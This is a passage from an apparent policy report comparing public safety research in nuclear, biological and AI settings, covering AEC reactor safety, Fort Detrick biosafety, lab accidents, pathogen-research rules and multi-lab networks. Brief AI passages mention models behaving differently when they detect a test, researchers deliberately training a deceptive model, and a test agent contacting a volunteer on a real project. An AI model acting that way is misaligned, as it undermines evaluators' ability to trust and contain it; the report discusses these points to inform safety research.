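
With small reactors, engineers could rely on the containment building to hold the radioactive material even if the fuel melted. In 1967 a group led by William Ergen of Oak Ridge National Laboratory warned that molten fuel from a large reactor might break through the containment. Large reactors therefore depended on emergency cooling to keep the fuel from melting. Late in 1970, engineers at the AEC's reactor testing station in Idaho began testing emergency cooling on a small model with a core about nine inches high. Steam and escaping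 water repeatedly carried the coolant out through the broken pipe before it reached the core.

The AEC answered that the model was too small and simple to represent a real plant. In June 1971 it issued temporary rules for emergency cooling, based largely on computer calculations. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a group of critics in Cambridge, Massachusetts, challenged the rules, and the AEC held public hearings from January 1972 to July 1973.

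Daniel Ford of the Union told the hearing that he and his colleagues at first believed they were alone in their concerns. *Challenging the Atomic Energy Commission on Nuclear Reactor Safety* quotes him as saying that when they visited Oak Ridge and the Idaho station, they were "quite surprised to find the reactions of men there so close to ours". Researchers from both places then testified that they doubted the calculations behind the rules. The labs had done good work, but the public learned how worried the staff were only because outsiders forced a hearing.

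Milton Shaw, who directed reactor development at the AEC, controlled the budget for reactor safety research. In 1971 President Nixon made the breeder reactor, which produces more fuel than it uses, the country's main goal in energy research. Shaw, who was in charge of building it, moved money and staff to the project from safety research on existing reactors. He also barred safety researchers from dealing directly with the AEC's regulators.

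Shaw thought a serious accident was more likely to grow out of small breakdowns than to begin with a huge pipe break, so he believed the AEC should concentrate on good design and construction. The accident at Three Mile Island in 1979 did begin with small breakdowns, although *How Milton Shaw Blew Nuclear Safety* (2010), a hostile blog post, describes his view as a mistake. The accident supports his theory, but it doesn't justify how he treated the researchers who disagreed with him.

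Alvin Weinberg, Oak Ridge's director since 1955, supported his staff's safety work. He recalled in his memoirs that Chet Holifield, a powerful congressman who supported the breeder, told him that if he was worried about reactor safety, "it may be time for you to leave nuclear energy". Weinberg lost his job in 1973, though safety was probably not the only reason. He had also been promoting the molten-salt reactor, which competed with Shaw's breeder for money.

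The hearings led the AEC to tighten its rules in December 1973. It lowered the maximum fuel rod temperature allowed in an accident from 2,300 to 2,200 degrees Fahrenheit and required stricter calculations, though the critics had wanted much more. By then the AEC's new chair, Dixy Lee Ray, had taken safety research away from Shaw and increased its funding, and Shaw had resigned. But the AEC had lost a lot of public trust. In 1974 Congress divided it between an energy research agency and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which opened in January 1975 with its own research office.

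### What public research found after the split

The best test of emergency cooling was the Loss-of-Fluid Test, a small working reactor in Idaho that researchers could deprive of water. The AEC planned it in 1963, but the first accident test with nuclear fuel did not take place until December 1978, when about 70 commercial reactors were already operating in the United States. Changes of plan and Shaw's demanding construction standards caused part of the delay.

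Emergency cooling worked in the tests, and the fuel stayed much cooler than the official calculations had predicted. The researchers at Oak Ridge and in Idaho had been right that the evidence was poor, but the systems worked better than they had feared. In the 1980s several other countries helped pay for further tests, until the program ended in 1985 with an experiment that melted some of the fuel. Three years later the NRC allowed companies to use more realistic calculations, which let some plants run at higher power. The nuclear industry gained from research that it had not paid for and that many of its supporters had resisted.

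The other large project was the Reactor Safety Study of 1975, led by Norman Rasmussen, a professor at MIT. His team tried to supply the probabilities that WASH-740 had left out. They listed events that could start an accident and multiplied the chance of each by the chance that each protection would fail. In an invented example, a pipe breaks once in 1,000 years and the emergency pumps fail once in 100 attempts, so both happen together once in 100,000 years. The calculation is reliable only if it accounts for failures with a shared cause. If two pumps each fail once in ten attempts, the chance of losing both is one in 100 if they are independent, but close to one in ten if the same mechanic is likely to leave both switched off.

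Rasmussen's team estimated that a reactor's core would melt about once in 20,000 years of operation. The study's summary compared the danger to the public from 100 reactors with the danger from falling meteors. Critics objected that the team had studied only two plants in detail and had understated later deaths from cancer. In 1978 a review panel led by the physicist Harold Lewis praised the method but found that the study greatly understated how uncertain its numbers were. The NRC withdrew its support for the summary in January 1979.

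Two months later, about half of the core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. American commercial reactors had run for about 400 reactor-years by then, so the study's estimate implied a 2 percent chance that any core would have melted. One accident cannot prove an estimate wrong, but this one made Lewis's criticism more credible. Workers had left valves closed on both backup water lines, the kind of shared mistake that can make such calculations wrong. These valves contributed little to the damage, however.

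The accident happened mainly because a relief valve stuck open while the operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling. Rasmussen's team had found that small leaks and human error contributed more to the danger than large pipe breaks. Few people had acted on this finding, and the AEC and its critics had spent years arguing about large breaks.

### What the industry did

The companies that built reactors also ran safety tests, often with public money. In the late 1960s and early 1970s, the AEC paid Westinghouse and General Electric to heat full-length dummy fuel rods with electricity and then cool them with water. These tests produced useful data on heat and steam, but the companies needed good results to sell their reactors.

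A bigger failure was not passing on what they knew. In 1977 a valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and operators there also turned off emergency cooling too soon. The plant was running at low power and suffered no serious damage. Engineers at Babcock & Wilcox, which had built both this reactor and the one at Three Mile Island, wrote memos urging the company to give operators clearer instructions, but it had not done so by the time of the 1979 accident. NRC staff also knew about the incident and did not warn other plants, so neither side had a working system for sharing such lessons.

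Utilities built one that December, when they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. Every company with a nuclear plant joined. The institute collects fault reports from all plants, sends experienced staff to inspect each plant, and grades it. Chief executives hear how their plants compare with others, and the industry's insurer considers the grades. In 1988, after the institute sent a harsh letter about Philadelphia Electric's Peach Bottom plant, the company's two top executives left. But the NRC had closed the plant the year before because operators were sleeping on duty.

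A typical plant had about seven sudden automatic shutdowns a year in 1980 and about one a year by the mid-1990s. The institute probably deserves much of the credit, though stricter NRC rules and the high cost of lost electricity also gave companies reasons to improve. The institute keeps its plant grades confidential, so outsiders cannot check them against later performance.

This industry effort only partly fits the economics of safety research. Another accident at any plant might have closed them all, so each utility had strong reasons to care about its rivals' plants, and the companies were willing to pay for inspections and shared reports. But they left most of the expensive experiments on melting fuel and emergency cooling to governments.

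### Contamination at weapons sites

The government's safety record at its own weapons sites was far worse than its research on accidents. At Hanford in Washington State, plants that made plutonium left about 56 million gallons of radioactive waste in underground tanks, some of which leaked. The plants also released radioactive iodine into the air in the 1940s and 1950s, and nearby residents did not learn how much until 1986. At Rocky Flats in Colorado, where workers shaped plutonium for bombs, serious fires broke out in 1957 and 1969. Federal agents raided the plant in 1989 over environmental crimes, and the contractor, Rockwell, later pleaded guilty. The Department of Energy now estimates that the remaining cleanup at its sites will cost more than $500 billion.

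Most of this damage came from factories, although the research laboratories also polluted some of their own land. The AEC and its successors owned the factories, set their production targets and enforced most of their safety rules. They also employed many of the world's experts on radiation, but this expertise did little good when the people responsible for production could overrule the experts and keep the results secret.

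In 1988, Congress set up an outside board to oversee safety at these sites. Stevens complained that none of its first five members had worked on weapons, and feared they would apply ideas from nuclear power plants to bombs. He may have been right about some technical points, but Congress set up the board because of what had happened during the forty years that insiders were in charge.

The cleanup bill is hard to weigh against the labs' achievements. No American weapon has ever caused an accidental nuclear explosion, but nobody knows how many the safety devices prevented. The contamination, by contrast, is certain and measurable. The labs did better at preventing sudden disasters, which would have embarrassed the whole program at once, than at preventing slow damage to workers and neighbors.

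### What carries over to AI

The first section's formula counts a finding once it reaches people who can use it, whether or not they do. Sandia's safety design therefore counted in full by the mid-1970s, even though about half of the stockpile still lacked it in 1990. A public AI network could likewise have a high net gain under the formula while companies ignored its findings. The network would need some way to get its findings adopted, such as a regulator's rules or a government's purchasing terms.

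Sandia had to persuade only one customer, the American government, and a single order from Cheney settled the matter of the SRAM-A. A public AI lab would have to persuade many companies in several countries. But a company can change the safeguards on a model it runs itself within days, while modifying a bomb means taking it out of service and replacing parts. If the companies were willing, an AI lab might therefore see its work in use much sooner than Peurifoy did.

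The technical methods carry over less well to AI. Engineers could burn a circuit board and learn how others like it would behave, but an AI model may act differently when it detects a test. The strong links also provide backup protection only to the extent that they fail independently. Two filters on an AI model may each stop 999 attacks in 1,000, but if the same wording gets past both, the second filter adds almost nothing. Walske could set a numerical safety standard because everyone agreed on what counted as a nuclear explosion. AI researchers disagree about which harms to count and have no long record of accidents from which to estimate how often those harms occur.

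The AEC's history is most relevant to a public lab that builds frontier models. Such a lab's managers would have a large project to finish, as Shaw did, and its safety researchers would sometimes slow that project down. Giving those researchers a separate budget, the right to publish a minority opinion and direct access to the regulator would address three of the problems at Oak Ridge and in Idaho. A public lab that only tests companies' models has less reason to hide bad results, although the ministers overseeing it may still want the AI industry to grow.

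AI companies could also copy the utilities' institute, but they would find it harder to run. In 1979 most American utilities were local monopolies, so a company in Ohio lost no customers by telling one in Florida how to run a reactor safely. AI companies compete for the same customers, and a detailed report of a failure in training may show a rival how the model was made.

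## The biological laboratories' record on safety

Modern laboratory biosafety, like nuclear weapons safety, began in a secret American military program. Public laboratories developed most of the basic methods of biosafety, but they also had some of the worst known accidents with dangerous microbes. Governments paid for experiments that made a few microbes more dangerous.

### Biosafety at Fort Detrick

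The US Army opened Camp Detrick, later renamed Fort Detrick, in Maryland in 1943 to develop biological weapons. It had a safety program from the start, but staff did much of the early work on open benches. The base's surgeon estimated that 13 to 48 percent of laboratory workers caught an infection, depending on the microbe they handled. *Pandora's Gamble* (Young, 2023), a journalist's history of laboratory accidents, counts more than 145 confirmed cases from 1943 to 1950. Of 17 workers who caught brucellosis during the war, at least nine were permanently disabled or medically discharged. None of the early cases was fatal, but three people at the base died of later infections, in 1951, 1958 and 1964.

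Arnold Wedum, a doctor and bacteriologist, arrived in 1946 and became head of safety. His staff investigated the cause of each infection. In one case, five people caught tularemia after someone dropped glass culture dishes, though three of them had no clear symptoms. The safety staff repeated the accident with a bacterium they considered harmless and found it in the air 70 feet away. Plastic dishes released fewer bacteria when dropped, so the base switched to them.

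Wedum's team also helped develop sealed cabinets with built-in gloves, ventilated suits, and ways to disinfect whole rooms. By 1955 the safety division had 25 to 30 people. *A History of the American Biological Safety Association*, by Barbeito and Kruse, who both worked there, describes it as the largest biosafety group anyone had assembled. In 1960 the division reported a large fall in infections and credited much of it to better experimental vaccines for the staff.

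Many scientists disliked the new rules. Wedum said in 1964 that medical researchers were more reluctant than engineers or chemists to let safety staff examine everything they did. Young describes researchers who accepted illness as part of the job and didn't want precautions to slow them down.

Secrecy slowed the spread of these methods. Wedum's first biosafety conference, in 1955, brought together 14 people from three Army sites, all of whom needed secret clearances. His staff published some general papers that year on the hazards of pipettes and syringes, but they did not publish their study of dropped dishes in a journal until 1961, four years after they described it to the conference. The conference opened some sessions to outsiders in 1957 and dropped classified material by 1964. The two main federal health agencies, the Centers for Disease Control (CDC) and the National Institutes of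 Health (NIH), first attended that year, 21 years after the base opened. In the first section's formula, productivity was high but the released share stayed low for years.

Universities, hospitals and companies had joined by 1966, and the companies brought ideas of their own. Dow Chemical developed the biohazard symbol. The Baker Company built a cabinet that protected both the worker and the sample, although Fort Detrick's staff had to modify it extensively before it passed their tests. A standard for such cabinets, written with help from nine manufacturers, came into use in 1976.

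Buying a good cabinet did not guarantee safety. Kruse and Barbeito, in the second part of their history, report a survey of 28 cabinets at the University of North Carolina. In the five years since installation, staff had tested only three, and 64 percent of the 28 had leaks in one of the main filters.

### Rules for recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s scientists learned to join DNA from different organisms. *Biosafety and Biosecurity in Containment* points out that many of them were biochemists, who had less experience of biological hazards than microbiologists had. Leading researchers asked their colleagues to pause some experiments. In February 1975 participants at a conference at Asilomar, California, agreed that the strength of containment should match the estimated risk.

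NIH, the main American funder of medical research, turned that principle into detailed rules in 1976. The rules set four levels of physical containment. To help meet the strictest level, workers began refitting a set of Fort Detrick's sealed cabinets from 1954 for recombinant DNA research in January 1977.

The rules are a condition of funding and lack the force of regulation, but an institution that takes federal money for this kind of research has to follow them in all such work, including projects that someone else funds. *Innovation in biosafety oversight* adds that Congress considered several bills to regulate the research and passed none, partly because the NIH system worked well. NIH relaxed the rules as scientists came to understand the risks better. Companies without federal money did not have to comply, although *Policy and Governance Perspectives for Regulation of Genome Edited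 Crops* credits the rules with influencing private research too.

NIH could therefore set safety standards for far more work than it paid for. A public AI network could attach similar conditions to its grants or computing time. Those conditions would reach universities and small companies, but not the frontier companies, which don't need the grants or the computing time.

### Accidents and an attack

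The deadliest known accident at a biological weapons site happened in April 1979, when a military plant in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, released anthrax spores and killed at least 66 people. The treaty banning biological weapons had been in force since March 1975 (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2025, *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences*), so the Soviet Union had an illegal program to hide as well as an accident. Officials blamed tainted meat, and the KGB took hospital records. In 1992 President Boris Yeltsin admitted that the military had caused the outbreak. A team led by the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson then showed that most victims had been in a narrow zone downwind of the plant.

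In the fall of 2001 someone mailed anthrax spores to American news organizations and two senators. Five people died and 17 others fell ill. The FBI spent years investigating Steven Hatfill, an innocent former Army researcher who later received a settlement worth $5.8 million. In 2008 prosecutors were preparing to charge Bruce Ivins, who worked on anthrax vaccines at Fort Detrick, when he killed himself. The Justice Department concluded in 2010 that Ivins had acted alone. A National Research Council panel found in 2011 that the scientific evidence by itself could not establish where the spores came from, and the case never went to trial.

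According to the Justice Department, a scientist whose job was to protect people from anthrax killed people with material from his own laboratory. *Pathogen Security* reports that the inquiry led the Defense Department to introduce much stricter security rules for its laboratories.

In June 2014 CDC discovered that one of its Atlanta laboratories had sent anthrax samples that might still be alive to colleagues who were not equipped to handle live anthrax. Dozens of employees may have come into contact with the samples, but none fell ill. CDC's own report in July found that the laboratory had no approved written plan for making sure the samples were dead. It also revealed that another CDC laboratory had accidentally sent a dangerous bird flu virus to the Department of Agriculture, and that CDC's leaders did not learn of that mistake for about six weeks.

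That same month, staff clearing out a Food and Drug Administration storage room on the NIH campus near Washington found forgotten vials of smallpox from the 1950s. At least two vials contained live virus, which by international agreement only one laboratory in Atlanta and one in Russia may keep.

In May 2015 a private laboratory in Maryland found live anthrax in a supposedly dead sample from Dugway Proving Ground, an Army site in Utah. A Pentagon review that July found that Dugway had sent live samples to 86 laboratories in the United States and seven other countries over about a decade, and later counts were higher. Nobody is known to have fallen ill. An Army investigation criticized complacent leadership and recommended holding 12 people accountable.

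*Effective methods for the inactivation of Francisella tularensis* recounts how two workers at a government institute in Beijing caught SARS in 2004 from virus that had not been fully killed, and a small outbreak followed. Although the case was well known, American laboratories made the same basic mistake ten years later in the Atlanta and Dugway accidents.

In 2019, the Army's medical research institute at Fort Detrick had to stop work with dangerous pathogens after CDC inspectors found lapses, including problems with how it treated its wastewater. An Army spokesperson said that no disease-causing material had been found outside authorized areas, according to Williams in *CDC Shuts Down Army Lab's Disease Research*. The institute resumed full work the following spring. Oversight worked in this case because a separate agency had the legal power to close the laboratory before anyone was hurt.

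### Research that made pathogens more dangerous

In 2011 two NIH-funded teams altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. Ron Fouchier led one team in Rotterdam, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka led the other at the University of Wisconsin. They wanted to know whether the virus could cause a pandemic and which changes health officials should watch for. Critics feared that the altered virus might escape or that someone might copy the work.

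In December 2011 the US government's biosecurity advisers asked for the papers to be published without their methods. Flu researchers agreed in January 2012 to pause similar work, and the pause lasted a year. After a World Health Organization meeting favored full publication, the advisers reviewed revised papers and approved Kawaoka's unanimously and Fouchier's by 12 votes to 6. Journals published both.

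By then the experiments were finished, so officials had to choose between spreading a dangerous method and suppressing a result that might help prevent a pandemic. They could have avoided much of the trouble by planning for a successful result before they funded the work. Later American rules moved in that direction.

| Date | US rules for federally funded research |
|---|---|
| March 2012 | Agencies must look for projects on 15 pathogens and toxins that someone could misuse |
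| October 2014 | The White House pauses new funding for work that could make flu, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous |
| December 2017 | NIH ends the pause, and a health department panel begins to review proposals |
| May 2024 | A broader policy is due to start a year later |
| May 2025 | President Trump suspends the most dangerous work and orders a replacement policy |
| July 2026 | The new policy bans funding for seven kinds of experiment |

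The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) covers experiments that could have serious consequences for society, such as helping a pathogen spread or resist treatment, or bringing back an extinct one. *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (Cobb, 2026) explains that earlier rules relied on lists of pathogens, while the new policy is based on what an experiment might lead to. If a project might fall under the ban, a single independent board must review it before an agency can fund it. Researchers must declare in writing whether their work qualifies, and the board can check up to a quarter of the negative declarations. Someone who fails to recognize and report banned work can lose federal funding for up to five years.

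Agencies have until mid-January 2027 to explain how they will apply the policy. The 2025 suspension continues until they have done so and the review system is in place. It stopped 40 projects, about half of them on tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. Even the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long wanted tighter control, thinks the vague wording could make the policy either too loose or too strict, according to Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026) ("Why new US rules on high-risk pathogen research are controversial"). A microbiologists' society told CIDRAP that the country should pay for safer facilities and training instead of banning research that could help treat disease (*Feds shut down 'dangerous' gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*).

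The policy leaves two large gaps. Companies can still fund experiments that NIH is not allowed to fund, because banning private work would require further legal action. The policy also generally permits purely computational work, including the design of new biological agents. The White House has promised to create a group to monitor advances where biology and AI meet.

### When studying a danger adds to it

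The formula in the first section leaves out any harm a laboratory might cause during its research. This omission hardly matters for most safety research, but for research on enhanced pathogens, the potential harm can determine whether the work is worth doing.

Suppose a natural pandemic has a yearly chance n of starting, and a year of research would reduce its harm by a fraction f. The laboratory has a yearly chance a of letting the pathogen infect someone, and each such infection has a chance c of starting a pandemic. If both pandemics would be equally bad, and the findings stay useful for T years, the research reduces total harm only when

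n × f × T > a × c

With invented values of 2 percent for n, one in 500 for a, and one in ten for c, the risk on the right is one in 5,000. To break even, the research has to prevent at least 1 percent of a pandemic's harm if its findings are useful for one year, or 0.1 percent if they are useful for ten.

Nobody knows the real risk. In 2014 Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby, a biosecurity expert, estimated that a laboratory doing this kind of flu research had between a one in 10,000 and a one in 1,000 chance of starting a pandemic each year. Fouchier replied that his own laboratory had so many safeguards that an infection would occur and then spread far less often than once in 33 billion years. The two estimates differ by a factor of more than three million. Fouchier knew his laboratory much better than his critics did, but he also had the most to lose from a ban. His figure depends on several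 safeguards failing independently, and the record at CDC and Dugway gives good reason to doubt that they would.

The dispute over the origin of Covid-19 has made the argument much more bitter. Some people think the virus escaped from a laboratory in Wuhan, where a public institute studied bat coronaviruses with some American funding. Others think the evidence points to infected animals. Scientists have not settled the question, so the case cannot be used as evidence for or against public laboratories.

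AI safety researchers face a milder version of the problem. For example, they may train a small model to deceive so they can learn how to detect deception. They can delete it afterwards, and it probably could not do much harm if it escaped. A capable model with its safeguards off is riskier, as the UK AI Security Institute found in July 2026 when one of its test agents approached a volunteer on a real software project. The Asilomar rule would apply here too, so laboratories should take more care to cut off more capable models from the internet.

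### Did private labs do better?

Private laboratories have also had serious accidents. In 1955 Cutter Laboratories, a California company, sold polio vaccine that contained live virus. It paralyzed well over 100 people and killed ten. Bernice Eddy, a scientist at the government's National Institutes of Health, had seen the company's vaccine paralyze monkeys and had warned her superiors, but they did not stop its release.

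Responsibility can be hard to assign even after an inquiry. In 2007 foot-and-mouth virus escaped from a site at Pirbright, England, that a government institute shared with Merial, a vaccine company. Investigators blamed leaking drains that served both, but could not tell whose virus had escaped. In 2019 a vaccine factory in Lanzhou, China, released bacteria that infected more than 10,000 people with brucellosis. The factory was a commercial business owned by a state-controlled company.

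These cases do not give an accident rate. *Biorisk Management in High-Containment Laboratories* points out that many infections go unrecorded because few countries require laboratories to report them or punish those that don't. Even laboratories that report infections may not know what caused them. In a survey of 3,921 laboratory infections presented in 1975, only 18 percent followed a known accident. Fort Detrick promised not to punish anyone who reported an exposure, but its staff still could not find the main causes of infection.

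American reporting rules make public research look less safe than private research. Institutions that receive NIH money must report serious accidents in recombinant DNA research, and anyone can request the reports under the Freedom of Information Act, according to NIH (2026). A draft policy from August would extend the rules to many more kinds of hazardous biological research, but still only at institutions that NIH supports. Private laboratories do have to report the loss or release of pathogens on a federal list, but the government publishes yearly totals without naming the laboratories.

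Suppose 100 public laboratories have 50 accidents a year and people hear about 80 percent of them, while 100 private laboratories have 100 accidents and people hear about 10 percent. The published record will show 40 accidents at public laboratories and 10 at private ones, so the public laboratories will look four times as dangerous when they are half as dangerous. Other invented numbers could make the private laboratories safer, and the published record isn't enough to tell which numbers are closer to the truth.

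Public and private laboratories also do different work. Companies have little reason to develop biological weapons, so disasters like the one at Sverdlovsk happen almost entirely at public laboratories. But a private laboratory can go unnoticed. In December 2022 a city inspector in Reedley, California, found an unlicensed one with hundreds of mice and containers labeled with the names of dangerous pathogens. In this extreme case, the laboratory had no federal research grant, so no funder was checking on it.

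Laboratory infections have fallen over the long run, even though more people now study more dangerous microbes, according to ABSA's *A History of the American Biological Safety Association*. Much of the decline is due to methods that began at Fort Detrick and that companies later improved and sold.

### The UK's AI Biosecurity Lab

In October 2026 Britain announced the AI Biosecurity Lab, an institution that will combine AI with biological research. It will have up to £300 million, of which £100 million is government money. According to the Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026), its first two tasks are to detect new biological threats earlier and to speed up the development of vaccines and treatments. It is also meant to make Britain more resilient to threats that AI creates.

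OpenAI will provide £100 million in computing and model credits, along with access to its most capable relevant models. Anthropic will provide up to £100 million in model credits, access and technical support. *UK funds £100m AI biosecurity lab with OpenAI and Anthropic* (Stan, 2026) points out that none of this is cash. A company can usually supply £100 million of credits for less than that, and the lab can't spend them on a rival's models or on salaries. Google DeepMind will join research projects and may give access to its own models, and Basecamp Research, a British company, will share its AI models for biology.

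Companies account for two thirds of the support by headline value, so the lab is not clearly a public lab in the sense used here. But nearly all the cash announced so far comes from the government, and ministers also hope to attract philanthropic money. The lab will be an independent nonprofit that works closely with the public health, animal health and defense laboratories. The medicines regulator will work with it on rules for drugs that AI helps design.

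Much of its work will not be AI safety research. A faster vaccine, for example, would help against any outbreak, whether or not AI contributed to it. Research on how criminals might use AI to cause an outbreak would count as AI safety research, but the government has not said how much of the budget will go to it. Counting the full £300 million would therefore overstate spending on AI safety.

The safeguards are still vague. A scientific advisory committee will support the lab, and the companies describe their model access as "trusted", which suggests some vetting of users. The government has not yet named a director, a site or a starting date, or said how many years the £100 million must last. It also has not published rules on which experiments the lab will refuse, who will review risky ones in advance, or how the lab will handle dangerous results. Without such rules, the lab could face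 the same choice that American officials faced over bird flu in 2011.

British law on dangerous microbes covers both public and private laboratories, and a separate agency, the Health and Safety Executive, enforces it. If an AI lab or its partners handle live pathogens, inspectors can stop the work, as the US CDC did at Fort Detrick. They have no comparable power over what the lab does with an AI model.

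## What dividing the work among many labs changes

Governments and private owners can each put their research money into one lab or several. Bell Labs was for decades a single, very large private lab, and CERN is a very large public one. The frontier AI companies have separate managers and investors, so private AI research already has some of the benefits of dividing the work. When OpenAI closed its Superalignment team, Anthropic and Google DeepMind continued similar research.

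A public network therefore has to offer something that competing companies don't. The most likely benefit is openness between its members, because companies rarely let a competitor check their work. One exception came in the summer of 2025, when OpenAI and Anthropic ran safety tests on each other's public models and published the results.

### When a government silences a lab

A government can stop a lab's research output by cutting its budget, changing its mission or blocking publication. Suppose each lab has a hypothetical 20 percent chance of this in any year. A single lab with the whole budget will produce, on average, 80 percent of what it would have produced undisturbed. Five labs with a fifth of the budget each will also average 80 percent in total, so dividing the work doesn't raise average output.

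The difference is in the worst case, a year with no output. The single site produces nothing in one year out of five. If each of the five sites independently faces the same risk, the chance that all of them produce nothing in the same year is 0.2⁵, or 0.032 percent. Partial losses become more common, though, since at least one of the five will produce nothing in about two years out of three.

This protection depends almost entirely on independence. Let c be the yearly chance that a single decision silences every site at once, and let i be each site's own chance of being silenced in a year without such a decision. To keep each site's total risk at 20 percent, i has to satisfy (1 − c)(1 − i) = 0.8. The chance that all five fall silent is then

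c + (1 − c) × i⁵

| Shared risk (c) | Each site's own risk (i) | Chance that all five fall silent |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20% | 0.03% |
| 5% | 15.8% | 5.01% |
| 10% | 11.1% | 10.00% |
| 19% | 1.2% | 19.00% |

The network's risk can't fall below the risk its labs share. If one government controls every site, nearly all the risk is shared, so opening four more labs barely makes the network safer.

Avoiding total loss can still be worth giving up some output. Suppose, much as in the earlier model of company spending, that the value of research grows with the square root of output. One site then delivers 80 percent of the full value on average, and five independent sites deliver about 89 percent. The five could lose up to 19 percent of their output to extra administration before the single site did better.

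### Other gains and costs

Separate labs can catch each other's mistakes. Two teams in a single lab could run the same test, but they would probably share software and data, and so repeat the same error. Rivalry can also make labs work harder, and a funder can move money to whichever lab does better. But rivals may hide results from each other or concentrate on whatever the funder measures. Labs can also specialize, for example in a language, a branch of science or work that needs a secure building.

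Checking a result requires repeating part of the work, but other duplication is wasteful, as when five sites each write the same testing software and hire their own security staff. Countries that pay for a shared lab also want jobs and contracts at home, so they may bargain for years over where to put it. Each decision is likely to take longer as more members have to agree.

Computing power is harder to divide than staff. Suppose a network has 25,000 chips, and one experiment needs 20,000 of them for a month. A single site with all the chips could run it, but if the chips were split evenly among five sites, any one site would need about four months. Linking machines in several countries is difficult because the chips exchange data constantly during training. But a thousand small experiments that need 20 chips each would fit just as well on five sites as on one.

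### Four large projects

CERN has one main site and one budget, but much of its science happens elsewhere. Its staff build and run the accelerators. The largest, the Large Hadron Collider, cost about 5 billion Swiss francs and started in 2008, several years late. Universities and national institutes design most of the detectors, cover much of their cost and analyze the data.

Two teams of about 3,000 scientists each, ATLAS and CMS, built different detectors for the Large Hadron Collider and analyzed their data separately. In July 2012 both announced a new particle of about the same mass, the Higgs boson, and physicists quickly accepted the discovery. In December 2015 both teams saw hints of another particle, but the hints disappeared when they collected more data. Two independent teams can therefore still be misled by the same coincidence, though less often than one team would be.

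CERN's members have had trouble agreeing on sites. Konrad Seifert, in an informal history of its founding, counts almost four and a half years from the first public proposal in 1949 to full ratification. Denmark, the Netherlands, Switzerland and France all offered a location. In the 1960s several countries competed to host the next big accelerator. The deadlock lasted until John Adams, who led the project, suggested building it beside the existing laboratory. The members approved this in 1971.

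CERN has survived political shocks well for a single laboratory. Spain left in 1969 and rejoined in 1983, and CERN ended its cooperation with Russia in 2024. Neither change stopped its research, because many other governments kept funding it. Having many funders may protect a lab as much as having many sites.

The Human Genome Project ran from 1990 to 2003 and cost about $2.7 billion in 1991 dollars. About 20 centers in six countries shared the work, which was easy to divide because each center could read its own stretches of DNA. Some centers also rechecked samples of each other's results. From 1996 the main centers agreed to publish new sequences within 24 hours, so they couldn't gain much by hiding data.

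In 1998 a new company, Celera, set out to sequence the human genome faster than the public Human Genome Project, for roughly $300 million. Celera started with better machines and used the public project's data, so the two projects' costs are not directly comparable. The public project responded by moving up its deadline for a first draft. American officials also concentrated their money on a few large centers, which suggests they thought the work had been too spread out for a race. Both sides announced drafts in June 2000, and the public project finished in 2003, two years ahead of its original schedule.

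The economist Heidi Williams later compared genes that Celera had sequenced first, and sold access to, with genes that were public from the start. Celera's genes led to about 20 to 30 percent less follow-up research and product development. This is evidence that releasing a larger share of results helps later research. But the public genes were released because of the publication rule, which a single public lab could also have followed.

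ITER, an experimental fusion reactor in southern France, has had far more trouble. Its seven partners are the European Union, China, India, Japan, Russia, South Korea and the United States. Europe and Japan argued over the site for about a year and a half before Japan gave way in 2005, in return for contracts, jobs and research facilities at home. The partners supply most of their shares as finished parts rather than money, so that their own companies get the work. South Korea and Europe each made sections of the vacuum vessel, and engineers found that some edges did not fit well enough to weld.

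In 2006, the seven partners building the ITER fusion reactor expected to start it in 2016 at a cost of about €5 billion. A 2024 plan moved the start of research to 2034, and the total cost is now likely to exceed €20 billion. The first reactor of this kind would have been hard to build anyway, but dividing the work among the partners made it harder. If each partner independently has a 90 percent chance of delivering on time and the reactor needs every part, the chance that it will be ready on time is 0.9⁷, or 48 percent. Seven labs working on separate projects, each with the same 90 percent chance, would on average finish 90 percent of them on time.

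The arrangement has also made ITER hard to shut down. The project continued while the United States was out of it from 1998 to 2003, and Russia kept supplying parts after it invaded Ukraine in 2022.

The American government opened a second nuclear weapons laboratory, at Livermore, in 1952, after the physicist Edward Teller argued that Los Alamos was moving too slowly on the hydrogen bomb. Los Alamos tested one that November, before Livermore had tested anything, and Livermore's first two tests, in 1953, failed. In 1956, Teller promised the Navy a warhead small enough for a submarine missile, while Los Alamos was more cautious. Livermore delivered the warhead by 1960, but engineers later found that a faulty safety device would have stopped many of them from working.

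Rivalry between the weapons labs probably gave the United States new warhead designs sooner, but it did much less for safety. In 1995 Galvin's task force wanted to move much of Livermore's weapons work to other laboratories to save money, but the government kept both Livermore and Los Alamos as weapons labs, partly so that each could review the other's weapons. Having two labs gave little protection against political decisions, however. When Congress halted nuclear testing in 1992, both had to stop.

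| Project | Structure | Cost | Result | Did division increase output? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CERN | One main site, many funders, two large rival experiments | About 5 billion Swiss francs for the largest collider | Discovery of the Higgs boson in 2012 | It made results more reliable, but the collider needed one site |
| Human Genome Project | About 20 centers in six countries | About $2.7 billion | Finished in 2003, two years early | Probably, because centers could work on separate pieces |
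| ITER | One machine built from seven partners' parts | From about €5 billion to over €20 billion | Start moved from 2016 to 2034 | No |
| Los Alamos and Livermore | Two rival labs with one owner | Two full laboratories, now costing billions of dollars a year | More warhead designs and, later, mutual review | Yes for weapon designs, but not much for safety |

The last column is a judgment, because no one can rerun these projects under a different structure. Dividing the work did best where each lab could finish something useful alone. Much safety research is like this, including most evaluations and interpretability studies on open-weight models. Training a frontier model is more like building ITER, because the separate pieces of work are of little use until they are combined.

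### The international network of AI institutes

The closest thing to a federated network of public AI labs is the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. The UK government announced the new name in December 2025 in *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, and Britain became coordinator. According to Yoo (2025), in *Global AI safety group rebranding reflects changing focus, South Korea says*, Britain had led the calls to drop the old name.

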